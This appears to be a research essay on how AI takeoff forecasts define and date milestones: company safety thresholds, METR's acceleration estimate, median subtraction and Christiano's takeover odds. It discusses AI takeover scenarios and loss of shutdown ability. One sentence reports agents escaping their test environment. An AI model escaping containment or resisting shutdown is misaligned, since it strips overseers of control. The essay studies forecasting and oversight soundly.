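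The automated coder has a looser definition than the superhuman coder, but it is no easier to check, because no company will try working without its software engineers and then without AI to see which loss reduces output more. The result would depend on how much AI helps now. If engineers get four times as much done with AI as without it, which was the average answer in Anthropic's April survey, the company should prefer to keep the AI once AI alone could produce a quarter of current output. If AI makes engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the top of METR's measured range, AI alone would have to produce 83% of current output.

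A superhuman coder in the strict sense probably doesn't exist yet. An automated coder might be close, or a company might already be running one internally, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

The definitions also keep changing. In November, Lifland and colleagues described the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. That is the third version in under two years. One earlier version had the 30-fold requirements, and the other required full automation of research and top human research taste. Their 2025 and 2026 forecasts for "the superhuman AI researcher" are therefore for slightly different events.

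### The thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have the same trouble with their safety policies. These name levels of AI research ability that call for extra precautions, so someone at the company has to decide when the AI has reached one.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

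The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The policy and METR also use different baselines. If AI was already helping a little in 2024 and 2025, progress is now more than 1.9 times as fast as it was before AI helped.

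People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments is a likely cause. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

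Within a week in November, people reached four different verdicts:

- On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold.
- On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.
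- On November 9, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. The words "or expect" in the policy make this possible. They are sensible in a safety rule because they let precautions start early, but they make the threshold a poor way to date AI progress, since the date Anthropic met it is the date the company changed its forecast.

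If the window opens at this threshold, and METR's early warning is the same test, the opening date could be July 15, November 10 or a date still in the future. The first two dates are almost four months apart, and the whole stage from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes less than five months in the reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

The answer would be different under other companies' thresholds. The table applies METR's estimate for Anthropic to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as if those companies had produced the same evidence.

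| Threshold | Would progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate meet it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: progress twice as fast as before AI helped much, plausibly because of AI | Borderline |
| OpenAI "High": AI is worth a capable mid-career research engineer to every researcher | The pace alone can't show this |
| OpenAI "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No, on pace |
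| Google DeepMind, acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, automation: AI can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost | The pace alone can't show this |

A journalist could truthfully report that AI research had passed a company's danger threshold or was less than halfway there, depending on which company's document they used.

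### What the published figures measure

Forecasts of how long takeoff will take have the same problem. In this table, the spreads for Davidson and for Kokotajlo and Lifland are 80% ranges.

| Forecast | Opens | Closes | What it measures | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of tasks in AI research | AI could do all of them | Time, in simulations | 4.3 years | 1.6 to 14.6 years |
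| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Time, by judgement | Under a year | Not given |
| Davidson, quoted by Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI research fully automated | No event | Pace of progress | 50% chance of three normal years in one | Not given |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Time, in simulations | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years |
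| FutureSearch forecasters, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Time, by judgement | 0.55 years | Not given |
| Lifland, 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Time, by judgement | 2 years | 20% chance of more than about 10 years |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI matters as much as people to AI research | Top-expert-dominating AI | Time, if the window opens before 2035 | 1.75 years | Not given |
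| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Chance before 2028 | 35–65% | Not given |
| Christiano, 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Chance within a year | One in three | Not given |
| Christiano, 2026 | November 2026 | AI takeover | Chance within three years | Near 50% | Not given |

The window in Davidson's 4.3-year estimate closes when AI research is fully automated. In Eth and Davidson's later work, the window opens at that point, and they think dramatically better AI could plausibly follow within months. The two estimates cover different stretches of the same takeoff, so both could be right, and the difference between years and months doesn't mean that Davidson changed his mind.

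Readers can also change the milestone when they paraphrase a forecast. Tadepalli sums up Lifland and colleagues' November forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. But their figure of 35 to 65% is for top-expert-dominating AI, which comes before superintelligence in their own scheme. Even a gap of only a few months between the two could move the forecast for superintelligence into 2028.

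Metaculus, a site where members of the public forecast events, has a question on the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence. Its definition of weak AGI is precise. A single system has to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. But an AI could transform research without anyone testing it on an old video game, and the period being forecast wouldn't start until someone did. The answers are therefore hard to compare with any row of the table, however good the forecasters are.

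### Christiano's three years

Three of the table's rows have no opening milestone, and their windows start on the day of the forecast. In the best-known of these, Paul Christiano warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9, 2026, of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

Christiano chose a three-year period and said the risk within it was high. The period is not an estimate of how long takeoff will last or when a takeover is most likely. Anyone who repeats his sentence a year later without its date shifts the end of the period from November 2029 to November 2030.

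Christiano defined the closing event fairly carefully. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that, under this definition, a takeover means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) has a looser headline about AI "outsmarting human control", which could describe something much less drastic. OpenAI's agents arguably outsmarted human control in July, when they got out of their test environment.

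The window would probably close before such a takeover. In an interview a week after the lecture (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said people would quite likely lose control of AI at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

Published probabilities can also rest on different assumptions. Christiano put the risk of takeover within a year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports this alongside his three-year figure. Only the three-year figure assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps, so subtracting 10% from 50% doesn't give the chance of a takeover in the second or third year. In the interview, Christiano put the one-year risk significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions. On matching assumptions, the chance of a takeover in the later two years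 would therefore be below 40%.

### Internal use, release and adoption

An AI can pass a milestone inside a company months before the public can use it. Suppose a company starts using a superhuman coder in January, releases it in July, and builds a superintelligence the following January. The window lasts twelve months if it opens with internal use and six if it opens with the release. If the company never releases the superintelligence, a forecaster who counts only released models will never record a closing date.

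The same choice affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) explains that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace. That argument no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. METR's figure of 1.9 is up from an earlier 1.7, and Mowshowitz attributes the difference to more recent internal models.

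A milestone can also refer to what AI could do or to what people use it for. Davidson's 20% counts tasks that AI could readily take over, even if people still do them all. By contrast, one of the methods in Lifland and colleagues' November update extrapolates a graph of how much of its own research Anthropic has automated, and forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

Actual use usually lags behind ability, because companies need time to reorganise and people have to check the output. If AI could do all of a company's research in March but the company doesn't hand over the last of it until September, a forecaster can close the window in either month. Mixing the two measures is worse, because a forecaster who opens the window when AI *could* do 20% of the work and closes it when companies *have* automated all of it adds the six-month delay in adoption to the length of the takeoff.

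A company desperate to keep up might also automate all its research before its AI can do the work well. Its share of automated research would then reach 100% without a superhuman AI researcher, and progress might even slow down.

### Two meanings of "1.7 times faster"

In August, the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was speeding up research labour by a factor of 1.7. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by the same factor. Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger effect than speeding up research labour by that amount.

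AI has to speed up research work by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. As Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, progress also depends on chips and data, which AI help doesn't directly increase. Research also gets harder as it goes on.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. Assume that half of ordinary progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the software half, by a factor *s*:

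overall speed-up = 0.5 + 0.5 × *s*

An overall speed-up of 1.7 then needs software to improve 2.4 times as fast. If we also assume that the pace of software progress grows with the square root of research labour, because experiments still need chips, labour would have to become 2.4², or about 5.8, times as productive.

That changes how much automation the figure implies. If 1.7 is the speed-up of research work, the earlier fixed-mix formula suggests that AI had automated about 41% of that work. If the speed-up is 5.8, the same formula gives 83%. A forecaster might put Anthropic at either end of that range without noticing that the choice depends on what the 1.7 measured.

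Confusing years of progress with calendar years causes a similar problem. If a forecaster says that superintelligence is "four years of progress away", a company moving at Anthropic's recent pace would reach it in about two calendar years. Quoting the forecast as "four years away" therefore roughly doubles the window for that company.

News reports can also misstate the baseline or the cause of a speedup. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as about twice as fast as a year ago, but the faster period had already begun by that point in the previous year. Newsroom America wrote that AI might be accelerating progress by a factor of two, which attributes the whole speedup to AI, whereas METR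 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Neither error is serious in a news story, but a forecaster who put the second version into a model would be using 2 where Lifland and colleagues used 1.7.

### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Forecasters often publish a median date for each milestone and leave readers to work out the time between them. Subtracting one median from another can give a badly wrong answer, as an example with three equally likely futures shows.

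| | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| Future B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2033 | 1 year |

Subtracting the median dates gives a window of four years, but the median window is one year, and none of the futures has a four-year window. The subtraction is a mistake because it takes the opening date from future B (2029) and the closing date from future A (2033).

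The average window does equal the gap between the average dates, and here both are about 2.7 years. But a government that needs two years to act would be in time in only one future out of three, even though both the 2.7-year average and the mistaken four-year figure suggest it would have time to spare.

Subtracting the median opening date from the median closing date can also understate the median window. If three windows open in 2027, 2028 and 2032 and last five years, one year and five years respectively, the median opening and closing dates are four years apart, but the median window is five years. Readers therefore can't correct the error by shortening every figure obtained by subtraction.

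Subtracting an end of one range from the same end of another fails for the same reason. In the table, the earliest opening is 2027 and the earliest closing is 2030, but none of its futures has a three-year window. Readers could measure the error in Greenblatt's forecasts only because he published both the median dates and the median window.

### Converting two figures to the same milestones

Readers can sometimes convert forecasts to a common pair of milestones. Davidson's 4.3 years and Lifland's two years aren't directly comparable, because Davidson's window opens earlier and Lifland's closes later. But a reader can roughly convert both to the time from an automated coder to full automation of AI research.

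The calculation for Davidson's figure needs three assumptions:

1. An automated coder arrives when AI could do 50% of the tasks in AI research.
2. The share of tasks AI could do rises evenly with technical progress, as it does in GATE above its threshold.
3. Progress speeds up exponentially, and is five times as fast at 100% as at 20%.

Going from 20% to 50% covers three-eighths of the distance to 100%. If *x* is the fraction of the distance covered, the share of the time still left is:

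(5^(−*x*) − 1/5) ÷ (1 − 1/5)

For three-eighths this is 43%, and 43% of 4.3 years is 1.9 years.

Lifland's figure requires two more assumptions: that a superhuman AI researcher amounts to full automation of AI research, and that the stage leading up to it takes about 47% of takeoff, as in the reconstruction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The result is 0.9 years.

The gap between the forecasts has shrunk from 2.3 years to about one, so the difference in milestones accounted for more than half of the apparent disagreement. Davidson's figure is still about twice Lifland's, and the size of the remaining gap depends on the first assumption.

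| Automated coder arrives when AI could do | Davidson's figure, converted | Lifland's figure, converted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of research tasks | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 60% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 70% | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |

The two forecasts agree if "automated coder" means automating 70% of research tasks but differ by a factor of almost three if it means automating 40%, and it is unclear from either forecast which percentage is right.

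The other assumptions are also uncertain. The 47% comes from an older model whose takeoffs accelerate more sharply, so the stage might take a smaller share of Lifland's two years. Davidson's research tasks include hardware research, which a superhuman AI researcher in Lifland's sense might not automate. The calculation also treats each median as if it described a single typical future, whereas a proper conversion would work through the simulations one at a time.

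Some figures can't be converted into a window. Christiano's 50% is a probability over a fixed period, and converting it would require the chance of a takeover in each month and the date of the chosen opening event in each possible future. Davidson's "three normal years in one" is only a pace.

Converting between milestones also fails when forecasters disagree about the part of takeoff that the conversion has to estimate. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and doesn't show whether superhuman researchers would soon lead to AI that matches experts at everything else. People who expect a long takeoff often think that last step depends on gathering data in other fields, which faster AI research might not speed up. Suppose one of them expects the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take five months. Applying Kokotajlo and Lifland's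 proportions to that figure would predict superintelligence about six months later, even though this person expects it to take longer.

### The case for rough milestones

Rough milestones can still be useful. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The leaders of AI companies did fairly well, though they are not known for careful definitions. By Todd's reckoning, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most.

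How precise a milestone needs to be depends on the length of the window. Six months of uncertainty about when the window opens is 5% of a ten-year window but 60% of a ten-month one. A delay of up to a year is therefore a small error for someone planning a career but a disastrous one for a government counting on a ten-month window.

Agreement about a milestone isn't always necessary. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. People who disagree about whether a superhuman coder exists might still agree that a company should have a tested way to shut down its agents. A milestone can also be precisely defined but unimportant, as *Montezuma's Revenge* shows.

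Other people can sometimes make a vague forecast more precise after it is published. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without giving a precise test for it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, then proposed a more precise version that events could prove wrong and worked out what would have to happen before then. This is useful, but the forecaster could have done it better, because only they know what they meant.

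### What a forecast should report

A published estimate of a window would be much easier to use if it included:

- **Both events**, with a test for each and the name of whoever is in a position to apply it.
- **Where the events happen**: inside a company or in a released product, and whether AI has to be able to do the work or already be doing it.
- **The distribution of the window itself**, measured within each simulated future, not just a median date for each end.
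- **The futures without an ordinary window**, including the share in which the closing event comes first or never comes.
- **The conditions**, such as whether companies go as fast as they can or take precautions.
- **The meaning of any speed-up**: whether it applies to coding, research work or overall progress, and compared with which period.
- **The date of the forecast**, and whether the forecaster thinks the window has already opened.

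With invented numbers, such an estimate might read: "As of December 2026, we estimate that if no government or company deliberately slows down, a median of 14 months will pass between a leading company's first internal use of an AI that could replace its coders and the last month in which the company could still shut its systems down. The 80% range is two months to nine years. In 6% of our simulations, the company loses the ability to shut its systems down before it starts using such an AI."
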